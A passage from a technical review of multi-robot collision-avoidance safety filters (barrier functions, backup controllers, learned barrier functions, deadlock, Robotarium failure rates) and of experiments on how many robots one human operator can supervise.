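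Splitting responsibility for avoiding a collision equally makes little sense when one robot is more agile than the other. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) divides it in proportion to how hard each robot can brake. The small robots had an acceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared and the large one had a limit of 0.5, so a small robot took four fifths of the responsibility for avoiding the large one.

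A robot also needs data only from robots within a certain radius, because beyond it even the worst possible manoeuvre by both robots satisfies the inequality. The radius depends on top speeds, braking and γ. In the braking version, it is about 0.9 metres for robots that drive at up to 0.3 metres a second and brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, with D at 0.2 metres and γ at 10.

Sensors can measure a neighbour's relative position and velocity, but not how hard it could brake. In the 2016 paper, each robot first assumes that its neighbour has the weakest brakes any team member might have, and raises the estimate whenever the neighbour accelerates harder than that. An estimate that is too low only makes the robot more careful. Robots can also use different values of γ without losing the guarantee, and the one with the higher value tends to go first. Wang and colleagues compare that robot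 to an ambulance in traffic.

The split makes the team slower. When the second robot is parked, the central filter lets the first approach at 0.64 metres a second because the filter can make the parked robot retreat. Under the split, the first robot must keep to 0.24 metres a second even though the parked robot uses none of its own share. In a simulation with 20 robots swapping places, Wang and colleagues found that the team took longer without central coordination.

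### Other ways to enforce a limit

Barrier functions have several rivals, and they differ mostly in how far they look ahead and in what they assume about the other robot.

A velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would bring two robots too close within a chosen time, say two seconds, if neither changed course. In the reciprocal version, each robot makes half of the smallest change that takes the pair out of that set. For the two robots 1 metre apart, that change is mostly sideways and only 0.1 metres a second for each, provided both pass on the same side. The barrier filter would have slowed each by 0.26 metres a second and left them facing each other. The reciprocal method's guarantee covers only the chosen time, and holds only if every robot adopts its new velocity immediately. Wang and colleagues judge that the method needs little computation but is unsuitable for fast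 manoeuvres, because it assumes unlimited acceleration.

Reachability analysis works backwards from a collision to find every state in which a robot's neighbour could force one, whatever the robot did. Outside that set, the robot can avoid a collision even with a hostile neighbour, as long as the neighbour obeys the physical limits in the model. Finding the set takes a lot of computation. Two robots with acceleration commands have four relative quantities, two for position and two for velocity. A grid with 100 values for each has 100 million points, and adding a third robot raises that to 10¹⁶.

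At every update, a predictive filter searches for a short sequence of commands that starts close to the nominal command and ends in a safe state, usually with all robots at rest. The robots carry out the first command, and the search starts again. If the next search fails, the robots can follow the rest of the previous sequence, so safety doesn't depend on finding a new plan in time. But for ten robots and a sequence of 20 steps, each search must solve for 400 unknowns, compared with 20 for a barrier filter.

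Another approach is to keep a simple backup controller ready to take over. In the Simplex architecture, the classic form of run-time assurance, a monitor lets a complicated main controller drive only while the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over one step later. The F-16's automatic pull-up is another example of run-time assurance. Suppose two robots approach each other at 0.3 metres a second each, the backup brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks ten times a second. Each robot needs 9 centimetres to stop, and one more step of driving brings them 6 centimetres closer together, so the monitor must switch while the gap is still at least 24 centimetres wider than the limit. Engineers need to verify only the backup and the monitor, but the robots stop abruptly and often.

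*A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* makes the switch less abrupt by blending the navigation command with the backup command. The filter tries the full navigation command first, then a mixture of 90 percent navigation and 10 percent backup, and so on down to the pure backup. It applies the first mixture after which every nearby pair of robots could still brake to a safe stop. All robots in a cluster must use the same mixture, because a check on two robots is valid only for the two commands they carry out. When the robots chose their mixtures separately, 26 of 50 simulated runs with 30 robots contained a pair of commands that failed the check. The common mixture removed these failures, but robots near others then spent 8.6 percent of their time on the pure backup instead of 0.7 percent.

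| Method | What the proof covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | The limit holds at all times, if the program always has a solution | Deadlock, and limits that can conflict |
| Reciprocal velocity obstacles | No collision within the chosen time, if all robots use the method | Takes no account of braking |
| Reachability analysis | The limit holds whatever the other robot does | Computation explodes with the number of robots |
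| Predictive filter | The limit holds, if a first safe plan exists | A much larger program at every update |
| Backup controller | The limit holds, if the backup works and the monitor switches in time | Frequent or abrupt stops |

### What the proofs assume

Vangasse and colleagues state some of their assumptions explicitly: the robots start in a safe state, their current state is known exactly, and the filter runs continuously. Most barrier proofs need these assumptions and several more. Real teams of robots meet them only approximately. The effect of failing to meet each one can be calculated for the two robots with a limit of 20 centimetres.

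The filter needs exact positions. If a tracking camera can misplace each robot by 3 centimetres, the computed distance can be 6 centimetres too large. The real distance can then drop to 14 centimetres while the filter keeps the computed one above 20. Raising D to 26 centimetres in the software restores the guarantee, provided the camera never misplaces a robot by more than 3 centimetres.

The motion model must also be right. Vangasse and colleagues compared commanded and actual velocities for simulated quadrotors running real flight software, and found an average difference of about 7 centimetres a second. If the two robots always close 7 centimetres a second faster than the filter commands, they settle 14 centimetres apart with γ at 1 and 19 centimetres apart with γ at 10. At those distances, the filter commands them to separate at 7 centimetres a second, which the error cancels. A steady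 error of this kind breaks the limit by a bounded amount, because the filter commands the robots to separate as soon as h is negative.

Overestimating a robot's braking is more dangerous. If the filter assumes that each robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it permits a closing speed of 1.79 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre. If a heavy load or a wet floor has reduced the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robots need 1.6 metres to stop but have only 0.8. In a test by Wu, a heavy simulated drone that used a lighter drone's braking figure came within 0.75 metres of a person, although the limit was 1 metre. This happened only at high values of γ. At low values, the drone braked early enough to stay outside the limit, so a cautious setting can hide a wrong braking figure until someone raises γ.

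The proof treats the filter as running continuously, but a computer updates the command at intervals and holds it in between. For robots that follow velocity commands exactly, a command that just satisfies the inequality and stays fixed for a time T changes h to

(1 − γT)h + T²‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

This cannot be negative if γT is at most 1. When γ is 10, the interval T can therefore be at most a tenth of a second. If the program hangs for a quarter of a second when the robots are 30 centimetres apart and closing at the permitted 0.83 metres a second, they end up 9 centimetres apart. There is no such simple rule for robots with limited braking, and Wu does not bound the effect of the interval.

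Old data has a similar effect. With γ at 10, the filter intervenes when it computes that two robots closing at 1 metre a second are 32 centimetres apart. If its position data is 0.2 seconds old, the robots are actually 12 centimetres apart and have already broken the limit. With γ at 1, the filter intervenes at a computed distance of 2 metres, so the same delay leaves the robots 1.8 metres apart, well above the limit.

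When the robots split the constraint, each relies on its neighbour to run the same filter. A second robot with no filter could keep driving towards the first at 0.5 metres a second. At the limit, the first robot's half of the inequality requires only that it stop approaching. Five centimetres inside the limit, with γ at 1, it has to retreat at only 3 centimetres a second, so the second robot drives into it. A faulty or hijacked robot would have the same effect. Giving the first robot the whole inequality prevents this, but that robot then has to retreat at 0.5 metres a second and needs free floor behind it. Wu handles people this way. The filter assumes that a person may accelerate towards the robot at up to 0.5 metres per second squared, so for a robot that can brake at 1.5, it uses a limit of only 1.

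Finally, the robots must start in the safe set. If the first pair starts 15 centimetres apart, the limit is already broken, and with γ at 1 the filter guarantees a distance of only 18 centimetres after one second and 19.8 after three. A safe start is hard to ensure because new limits can appear during a job. In Wu's simulated warehouse, robots must stay at least half a metre from people, but a hazardous load must stay at least 2 metres away. A robot that picks up such a load 1 metre from a worker breaks the new limit at once. Wu's filter therefore postpones the pickup until the new limit would hold with some margin. Without that check, 217 pickups in one set of simulations began inside a forbidden zone.

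Engineers can compensate for many of these errors by increasing D, if they know how large the errors can get. But increasing D from 20 to 30 centimetres more than doubles the floor area each robot needs, and a team that fitted through a doorway side by side may have to queue. No practical margin protects a robot from a neighbour that ignores the filter and keeps approaching.

### When no command satisfies every limit

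Even if all these assumptions hold, the filter may have no safe command to choose. For example, suppose three robots are in an aisle too narrow for passing. The middle one is standing still, and the other two are approaching it from either side at 0.92 metres a second, each 1 metre away. All three can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and D is again 0.2 metres. Each outer robot and the middle one could stop in time from a closing speed of up to 1.26 metres a second if both braked fully. The two outer robots are 2 metres apart, so they may close at up to 1.90 metres a second, and they are closing at 1.84. Every pair therefore satisfies its barrier function.

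A violation is nevertheless unavoidable, because each outer robot needs 85 centimetres to stop and has only 80 before it breaks the limit. The middle robot could help one of them by moving away from it, but would then be moving towards the other. The barrier for each pair assumes that the middle robot's full braking power is available to that pair, so the filter in effect counts the same power twice.

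Wu proves that three robots can also get into such states on an open floor, where they are free to swerve. Assuming weaker brakes than the robots have does not solve the problem for large teams. If the barriers are based on only a fraction θ of the true braking power, a line of m robots can still be trapped whenever θ(m − 1) > 1, so six robots are enough when θ is 1/4. In Wu's simulations, all 466 violations under the full filter began within a second of such a conflict.

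An ordinary solver reports only that it has found no solution. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, derived a test that also shows why. The test gives each constraint a weight, adds up what the weighted constraints require, and compares the total with what the motors can supply. If the requirement exceeds the supply for at least one choice of weights, no safe command exists. In the aisle, the two constraints on the middle robot require acceleration in opposite directions. With equal weights, that robot's contribution cancels out, so giving it a stronger motor would not help. Changing γ alters what the constraints require but not what the motors can deliver.

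The same calculation suggests that when two robots share a constraint, the one with more room to manoeuvre should take most of it. In Sah and Keshavan's simulations, this cut the proportion of updates without a solution from roughly 50 percent to 6.2 percent. However, the test applies only to a single moment, so a team that passes it may fail it a second later.

Wang and colleagues chose a stricter barrier function, which keeps enough room for each robot to brake to a stop. Whenever the program has no solution, the robot brakes fully until it stops. In the aisle, this rule would have limited the outer robots to 0.89 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, just slow enough to stop in time. The filter intervenes more under this rule. In a simulation with two robots, it changed their commands for a total of 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 under the ordinary barrier. The supporting calculation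 also assumes that both robots start braking at the same moment.

Another remedy lets the solver break a constraint slightly but adds a penalty for the violation. The program then always has a solution, but the limit is no longer strict. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prove a bound on the violation and enlarge the safety distance to compensate. For the first pair of robots, if γ is 1 and the solver may exceed the permitted closing speed by 5 centimetres a second, the robots can settle at 16 centimetres. Setting D to 24.5 centimetres in the software brings the real minimum back to 20. A higher penalty reduces the violation, but Rostomyan and colleagues show that some of it remains because robots have a maximum deceleration.

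### Deadlock

A proof of separation also holds for a group that never moves. If each of the first two robots has its destination behind the other robot, both creep up to the limit and stop. The planner keeps commanding 0.5 metres a second forwards, and the filter keeps reducing it to almost nothing. Nothing has malfunctioned, but without a change of plan or some disturbance the robots will stay there until their batteries run out.

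*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) describes deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the nominal command pushes each robot towards its goal and the safety constraints push back just as hard. This happens on the edge of the safe set, where any further progress would break a limit. A small disturbance can free the robots, because an exact head-on approach is a special case. But according to *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), they are not guaranteed to stay out of deadlock. The 2022 paper gives a procedure that each robot can run for itself and that provably gets the robots out of deadlock and to their goals.

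Random nudges can fail because two robots may dodge to the same side. Wang and colleagues therefore have every stuck robot shift to its own left. Two robots facing each other at 20 centimetres, each moving sideways at 0.1 metres a second, circle clockwise and are side by side in less than two seconds. The filter stays active throughout, so the manoeuvre does not weaken the safety guarantee. It works if the constraints leave the robot some room to move; otherwise, the robot stays put. Robots can also keep moving for ever without making progress, which engineers call livelock. Wang and his co-authors trace this to the design of the filter, which has no information about the planner's goal.

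Rostomyan and colleagues instead prevent deadlock in advance. A table of numbers specifies how far each robot yields to each of the others, and they prove that no deadlock can occur if the numbers and the nominal controller are suitable. Someone has to choose those numbers before the robots start, and the team can use only planners that meet the proof's assumptions.

Vangasse and colleagues encountered a different kind of standstill, with an operator in the loop. In their design, the operator flies a leading drone, and the drones behind it form a chain that keeps an unbroken line of sight to a base station. The safety limit is that each drone stays within view of the next. With a strict filter alone, the followers had no reason to move, because standing still satisfied all their constraints. The leader flew to the edge of the first follower's view and stopped there, in every run. (A program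 played the operator's part in these simulations.)

They solved this with a second, smaller field of view inside the real one. When the leader leaves the smaller field, a soft constraint pulls the follower after it, well before the strict limit takes effect. The proof depends only on the strict limit, so designers can tune the soft one freely. In a simulated tunnel, the leader reached its goal about 12 seconds later than it would have alone. With three links of 2 metres each, the leader can never get more than 6 metres from the base, however hard the operator pushes the joystick.

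## Simulations and laboratory robots: how often the limits are broken

The Robotarium's safety filter has to work with code written by strangers, without any information about what the code is meant to do. The designers also wanted the laboratory to run around the clock, and *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* notes that under continuous operation even a small probability of collision becomes a near-certainty.

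### The Robotarium's record

The laboratory's two papers from 2016 each show robots swapping positions, which sends most of them towards the middle of the table at the same time. In the April paper, four robots did this with a filter that updated about 20 times a second. In the September paper, Pickem and colleagues used ten robots and a faster filter. Both papers provide a plot of the robots' paths and a video, but neither reports how many times the swap was repeated, how close the robots came to each other, or what happened without the filter. The swaps show that the filter can work on real robots, but not how often it fails.

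Outside users soon relied on the Robotarium's filter to run programs that had no collision avoidance of their own. A formation program from Dallas and a rendezvous program from Illinois both treated robots as points without width, and both ran on real robots with the filter in place.

Pickem and colleagues also measured how far the robots departed from their commands. Across 30,000 data points, the robots drove at 81 to 86 percent of the commanded speed and turned at only 46 percent of the commanded rate. Driving too slowly is usually harmless, but a robot that turns too slowly may keep heading for a neighbour it should be steering away from. After the team built these factors into the simulator, simulated and real paths differed by an average of 5 millimetres. That figure ignores timing, so a robot that follows the right path two seconds late still has a small measured error. Timing matters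 for collisions because two robots can safely cross the same spot only at different times.

The Robotarium opened to the public in August 2017. Egerstedt (2020), the laboratory's founder, recalls in the talk *Robotarium* that early submissions broke a lot of robots. Robots hit each other and the edge of the arena, and drones fell out of the air. Egerstedt credits the barrier filter with solving many of these problems, and shows 35 robots that were all told to drive through one point and spiralled around it instead. But the 2016 papers already describe the filter as the default setting, so some robots may have broken while it was running. Egerstedt gives no count of collisions with or without the filter.

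Use of the Robotarium grew quickly. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) reports hundreds of users and thousands of experiments. The best reliability figure comes from *The Robotarium: Automation of a Remotely Accessible, Multi-Robot Testbed* (Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021). In a year of autonomous operation, 0.76 percent of 3,402 submitted experiments, or about 26, failed and needed a person to fix the problem. This is about one every two weeks.

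This failure rate is low for a public laboratory, but it includes every experiment in which a person had to intervene, whatever the cause. In the 2016 endurance tests, for example, people had to intervene three times in 408 charging cycles because a robot's onboard software froze. The rate would also leave out any case where two robots touched and kept driving. The number of broken separation limits could therefore be higher or lower than 26.

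### Filters for mixed teams

Barrier filters for robots with different brakes also date from 2016, when Wang and colleagues demonstrated theirs in a simulation and on one large and three small robots. Ten years later, *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* provides proper counts of violations. Its simulated teams mix five types of robot, from machines that can move in any direction to car-like ones that cannot reverse. The robots cross an area of 11 by 11 metres between random points, in 50 runs of up to 50 seconds for each team size. A run counts as a violation if any two robots are closer than the required distance at any control update. That distance includes a margin, so not every violation is a collision.

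| Filter | Runs with a violation, 10 robots | 20 robots | 30 robots | Robots reaching their goals, 30 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup filter that uses each robot's own braking and turning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Backup filter with one braking model for all | 2% | 12% | 28% | 75.8% |
| Barrier filter alone | 2% | 52% | 86% | 90.2% |
| Barrier filter with constraints from backup manoeuvres | 6% | 44% | 84% | 60.5% |
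| Barrier filter that expects the worst from every neighbour | 10% | 90% | 100% | 6.7% |

The plain barrier filter does well with ten robots, averaging 0.02 violations per run, and badly with thirty, averaging 3.70. The number of pairs of robots rises about tenfold, from 45 to 435, which explains only part of the 185-fold increase in violations. Crowding must also have caused many more violations per pair, as one would expect if a robot's constraints conflict more often when it has several neighbours at once.

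Results were worse when each robot's filter treated every other robot as an obstacle that might move against it at full speed and would never help to avoid a collision. With 30 robots, hardly any reached their goals, and every run still contained a violation.

The backup filter prevented all violations but reduced arrivals, which fell from 98 percent of robots in teams of ten to 85.6 percent in teams of thirty. More robots arrived under the plain filter, but only 79.5 percent did so without breaking the limit. If a violation counts as a failed job, robots complete more jobs under the backup filter.

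A test with five real robots gave a similar result. They had to cross a shared central area at up to 0.3 metres a second. All five reached their goals under the backup filter, but a collision occurred under the plain barrier filter. The robots were all the same make, configured to move like the five types, so the test did not include the differences in weight and tyres of a real mixed fleet.

### People who ignore the robots

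Wu also includes people, simulating a 12 by 12 metre warehouse with eight robots and four people who walk around as if the robots were not there. Without a filter, all 100 episodes contained a violation, compared with 22 percent with Wu's filter. That figure rose to 40 percent when robots carried loads in combinations that the designers had not listed.

These percentages make the filter look worse than it is, because a single step over a limit counts the whole episode as a violation, and each episode has 800 control steps over 40 seconds. With the filter, an average of 6 to 48 steps per episode broke a limit, depending on the scenario, compared with 551 to 754 without it. The deepest intrusion was typically 10 to 17 percent of the required distance, or 5 to 9 centimetres for a half-metre limit. In more than half the cases, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation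 began. Often a person was approaching a robot whose constraints left it no safe way to move away.

Wu also found that in 5.6 percent of the roughly 79,000 states the standard team visited, no combination of commands could satisfy all the constraints.

With 32 robots, 70 percent of the episodes contained a violation, but most of the increase comes from counting four side-by-side copies of the warehouse as one episode. If each copy independently had a 22 percent chance of a violation, 63 percent of the episodes would contain at least one. Anyone comparing violation rates between studies has to check for this, because the rate per episode rises with team size even if each robot is as safe as before.

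When the filter was more cautious and treated every load as hazardous, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 22 to 16 percent, but the robots made only two thirds as many deliveries as usual. Improving the planner worked better. Wu trained a neural network to choose nominal commands with the filter in place, and penalised the network whenever the filter had no solution. With the filter still checking every command, violations fell to 12 percent of episodes and deliveries hardly changed.

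### Learned barrier functions

Other researchers train a neural network to learn the barrier function itself. Engineers can write this function by hand for wheeled robots, but a valid one is hard to find for drones with limited motors. The learned function must also work for any number of neighbours, so researchers usually represent the team as a graph in which each robot is a node linked to the robots within sensing range. The same network processes each robot's part of the graph, whether the team has eight robots or a thousand.

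The first version, in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), kept at least 99.12 percent of the robots free of collisions in tests with growing numbers of robots and obstacles. The share that also reached their goals dropped to 84 percent with 128 robots.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) improved the training in *GCBF+*. Their software simulates a team and labels a state safe if the robot avoids collisions for a fixed number of steps afterwards, usually 32, and unsafe if there is a collision. One network learns to output positive numbers for safe states and negative numbers for unsafe ones. A second network learns to issue commands that satisfy the barrier condition. Training took about three hours on a desktop computer. It used only eight robots, while the tests used up to 1,024. For each setting, they trained three policies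 and ran each on 32 random layouts, for a total of 96 runs per setting.

They also retested a modified form of the 2023 method in tighter spaces and with limits on the motors. In the environments with more complicated motion, including one with realistic small drones, fewer than 10 percent of the robots using it reached their goals without a collision, compared with just over 55 percent for the new method. A high safety rate may therefore depend as much on the test conditions as on the method.

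When Zhang and colleagues tested 1,024 robots with 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent reached their goals safely, but in the two-dimensional version of the test the robots took up less than 1 percent of the floor. Zhang and colleagues also tested 1,024 robots without obstacles in a much smaller area, where the robots filled about 13 percent of the floor. As more robots were packed into a fixed area, the share reaching their goals fell, probably because of deadlocks that the learned controller could not resolve. A rival controller trained only with rewards and penalties still got almost every robot to its goal, but with many more collisions.

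Hand-written barrier filters also performed poorly in these tests. With a cautious setting (γ = 0.1), they were about as safe as the learned version, but many robots did not reach their goals. With γ = 1, they were less safe because they required more braking than the motors could deliver.

*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to mixed teams. Its network receives a description of how each robot can change its velocity from its present state, so it can handle types of robot that were absent from its training. In 32 simulated layouts without obstacles, no robot broke a limit in teams of 16 or 32. With 128 robots, 98.9 percent stayed within the limits throughout and 95.2 percent also reached their goals.

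Both research groups count robots, whereas Wu counts episodes, and the two measures can differ greatly. A safety rate of 98.9 percent means that about 45 of the 4,096 robots in those 32 runs broke a limit. Each violation involves at least two robots, so up to 22 of the 32 runs may have contained one. An operator responsible for the whole team would care most about the number of runs without a violation, which can't be calculated from the published rate.

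When Kim and colleagues left car-like robots out of the training and then added them to the team, the average safety rate was 86.1 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for types included in the training. Leaving out robots that could only drive forwards caused no such drop, perhaps because in that case the network had trained with car-like robots, which are similar.

Learning weakens the formal guarantee. The theorem in Kim and colleagues' paper holds if the learned function is positive only at collision-free states and the commands always satisfy the barrier condition. Training adjusts the networks to meet both conditions but checks them only on samples. The networks may be wrong at states that were not sampled, and an adjustment that corrects them at one state can make them wrong at another.

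The other weak point is that no filter checks the trained policy's commands before they reach the robots. Kim and colleagues solve the quadratic program, which finds the nearest safe command, only during training, so that the policy can learn to imitate its answers. The limits are therefore not enforced in use, even if the policy is safe. Kim and colleagues leave formal guarantees for the learned policy to future work. A designer could add a hand-written filter after the policy, but would still have to find a valid barrier function.

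### How far the tests challenge the proofs

A simulation can test only the assumptions that its programmers allow to fail. In the runs with the backup filter, the same equations of motion are used to predict each robot's stop and to move the simulated robot. The theorem therefore applies almost directly, and a violation would have suggested a programming mistake or robots that came into range too fast to stop. The absence of violations is some reassurance that the software works, but little evidence that the limits would hold with worn brakes or wrong positions. Wu's simulation tests more, because it introduces robots and loads that the designers had not planned for and constraints can conflict, but the simulated people never accelerate harder than the filter assumes they might.

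The Robotarium tests the motion model on hardware, with motors that fall short of their commands, a wireless network and a computer that updates at intervals. A camera above the table locates each robot by reading a printed tag on it. Commercial motion-capture systems locate robots with several cameras, and both methods give one computer good position data for the whole team. By September 2016, the robots no longer carried distance sensors. If a user's program needed sensor readings, the server could calculate from the camera's data what such sensors would have measured.

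None of the violation counts above comes from real robots that had to find one another with their own sensors. Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues give their simulated robots a laser scanner, but use it to detect obstacles, and the network receives information about neighbouring robots separately. A larger safety distance can compensate for a sensor error of a few centimetres, and the proofs allow for this. But if a robot fails to detect a neighbour, increasing the safety distance does not help, because the robot's filter has no constraint for that pair.

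### What a run of clean trials supports

The rule of thumb of 3 divided by N comes from a short calculation. Suppose that each trial has a probability p of a violation. The probability that N independent trials are all clean is then (1 − p)^N. Statisticians take as the 95 percent upper bound the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

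| Clean trials | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backup filter, 30 simulated robots | 50 | 5.8% |
| Backup filter, all three team sizes together | 150 | 2.0% |
| Learned policy of Kim and colleagues, 16 simulated robots | 32 | 8.9% |
| Backup filter, five real robots | 1 | 95% |

The 2 percent bound from all 150 runs is too favorable to the filter, because runs with ten robots provide little evidence about the danger with thirty. For a crowded team, 5.8 percent is the better figure. The single run with real robots rules out almost no violation rate, so it is a demonstration, much like the position swaps of 2016.

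Trials must also be independent. The 50 runs contain up to 50,000 control steps, but these are not 50,000 independent trials, because each step begins where the last one ended. Zhang and colleagues' 96 runs come from only three learned policies. If training occasionally produces a bad policy, a sample of three could easily miss it, however many layouts each policy is tested on.

The published counts are large enough to compare filters in crowded teams, but far too small to show that violations are rare enough for daily use. With 30 robots, the backup filter had violations in none of 50 runs and the plain barrier filter in 43, too large a difference to attribute to chance. With ten robots, the backup filter had violations in no runs and the plain barrier filter in one, which doesn't show that either is better. Even zero violations in 50 runs is compatible with a failure rate of 5.8 percent.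 At the Robotarium's pace of 3,402 experiments a year, that rate would mean nearly 200 experiments with a violation.

A laboratory would need about 10,000 trials without a broken limit to show with the same confidence that the average is below one a year. A simulator can run that many, but it shares the filter's assumptions. Real robots could too. In the 2016 endurance tests, an experiment and the recharging after it took about six minutes, so 10,000 of them would take six weeks of continuous running. The Robotarium's server already logs data from users' experiments, so its staff could look for broken separation limits in thousands of past runs.

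## Experiments on operators: how many robots one person can supervise

An operator can solve only one difficult problem at a time, even though a server can send ten robots new commands thirty times a second. The number of robots one operator can supervise therefore depends on how long each robot can work without help and how long the operator takes to help it.

### The fan-out estimate

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two in a formula for fan-out:

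fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If each robot runs alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise (50 + 10)/10 = 6 robots. The operator spends 10 seconds on each robot in turn, and the first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the sixth.

A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. At half speed, the same robot might take 100 seconds to reach the next obstacle, which raises its fan-out to 11. But 11 robots at half speed cover no more ground than 6 at full speed.

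In 2004, Olsen and Wood tested the formula in *Fan-out*. Participants searched simulated mazes for ten targets with 18 robots, more than anyone could use at once. The measured fan-out was the average number of robots making progress. Participants competed in groups of eight for cash prizes, because some students in earlier tests had collected their pay without really trying. The simplest type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, a second bounced off and kept going, and a third planned a way around any obstacle within sensor range.

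| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Removing some of the obstacles nearly doubled the best robot's fan-out, and using a screen too small to show the whole maze reduced it by about a fifth. A figure such as "five robots per operator" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the task and the interface.

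Neglect time was harder to measure than expected. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot at a random spot with a random goal and timed how long it made progress. The measured times were much too long, because real operators stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get past an obstacle. The simulated robots also never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

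### Waiting, switching and lost awareness

In the example with six robots, the operator has no spare time, and the schedule works only if every robot needs help exactly on time. If the 50 and 10 seconds are averages of times that vary at random, robots sometimes need help at the same time. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, a robot that needs help waits an average of 14 seconds for the operator. On average, about one of the six robots is waiting, even though the operator is idle 19 percent of the time.

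Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Switching between robots also lengthens each interaction, because the operator has to work out what the next robot was doing. If switching takes 3 seconds and the average wait is 12, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 50/(13 + 12) + 1 = 3. A waiting robot doesn't take up the operator's time, so the waiting term penalizes slow service more than it measures workload.

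In one experiment, twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a schedule. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of delay, compared with 35 for queues. They accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, with the time operators spent solving problems included in the total.

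Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent in the harder session. The reduction was still 36 percent with the most automated version of the software, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions is tentative.

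Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance worsened once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With that limit, the operator in the example could supervise four robots instead of six.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared several fan-out formulas with what operators achieved. Twelve people, ten of them students, had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze using two, four, six or eight simulated robots. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map. This task stood in for identifying something on video. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, while teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best team size was therefore between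 four and six.

The original formula's prediction of this number rose with the size of the team used for the measurements, and was right only when that team had six or eight robots. With only two robots, operators had time to attend closely to each one and kept interrupting it, which shortened the measured neglect time. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions more consistent, but they were too low.

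Neglect time therefore depends on the operator as well as the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. Suppose an operator distrusts the robot that can run for 50 seconds and returns to it after 20. The fan-out is then only 3, and a more capable robot would not help unless the operator learned to trust it. If the operator is overconfident and returns after 80 seconds, the old formula gives a fan-out of 9. But each robot then stands idle for 30 of every 90 seconds, so on average only six of the nine are in use. In Perkins and colleagues' experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and their new model was more accurate.

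### Searching with 4, 8 and 12 robots

The best-known experiments on team size use a simulated search for disaster victims. In Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues' *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), operators did better with eight robots than with four or twelve. Their workload rose with every increase in team size, and the results per robot fell. The study puts the limit for direct human control at 8 to 12 robots.

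That limit applies to operators who both steer the robots and look for victims. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) tested the two jobs separately to see which one overloads operators. Operators who only explored with twelve robots covered about as much ground as those who did both jobs, and reported a similar workload. Those who only looked for victims found twice as many as operators who did both jobs, and reported a much lower workload. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded that navigation is the bottleneck and the best candidate for automation.

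Changing how operators receive the video made less difference. Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, replaced live video with still panoramas that operators could examine when they had time. Operators found as many victims as with live video, but marked the victims' positions on the map less accurately.

Wang, Lewis and Chien tested automated navigation in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* with 60 people from the University of Pittsburgh community, none of whom had controlled robots before. Each pair of participants shared control of 24 robots for 25 minutes. Pairs whose robots planned their own routes found an average of 15.9 victims, compared with 12.3 for pairs who set the routes by hand. The whole gain came from searching a larger area. When pairs set the routes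 by hand, about four of the 24 robots never received one.

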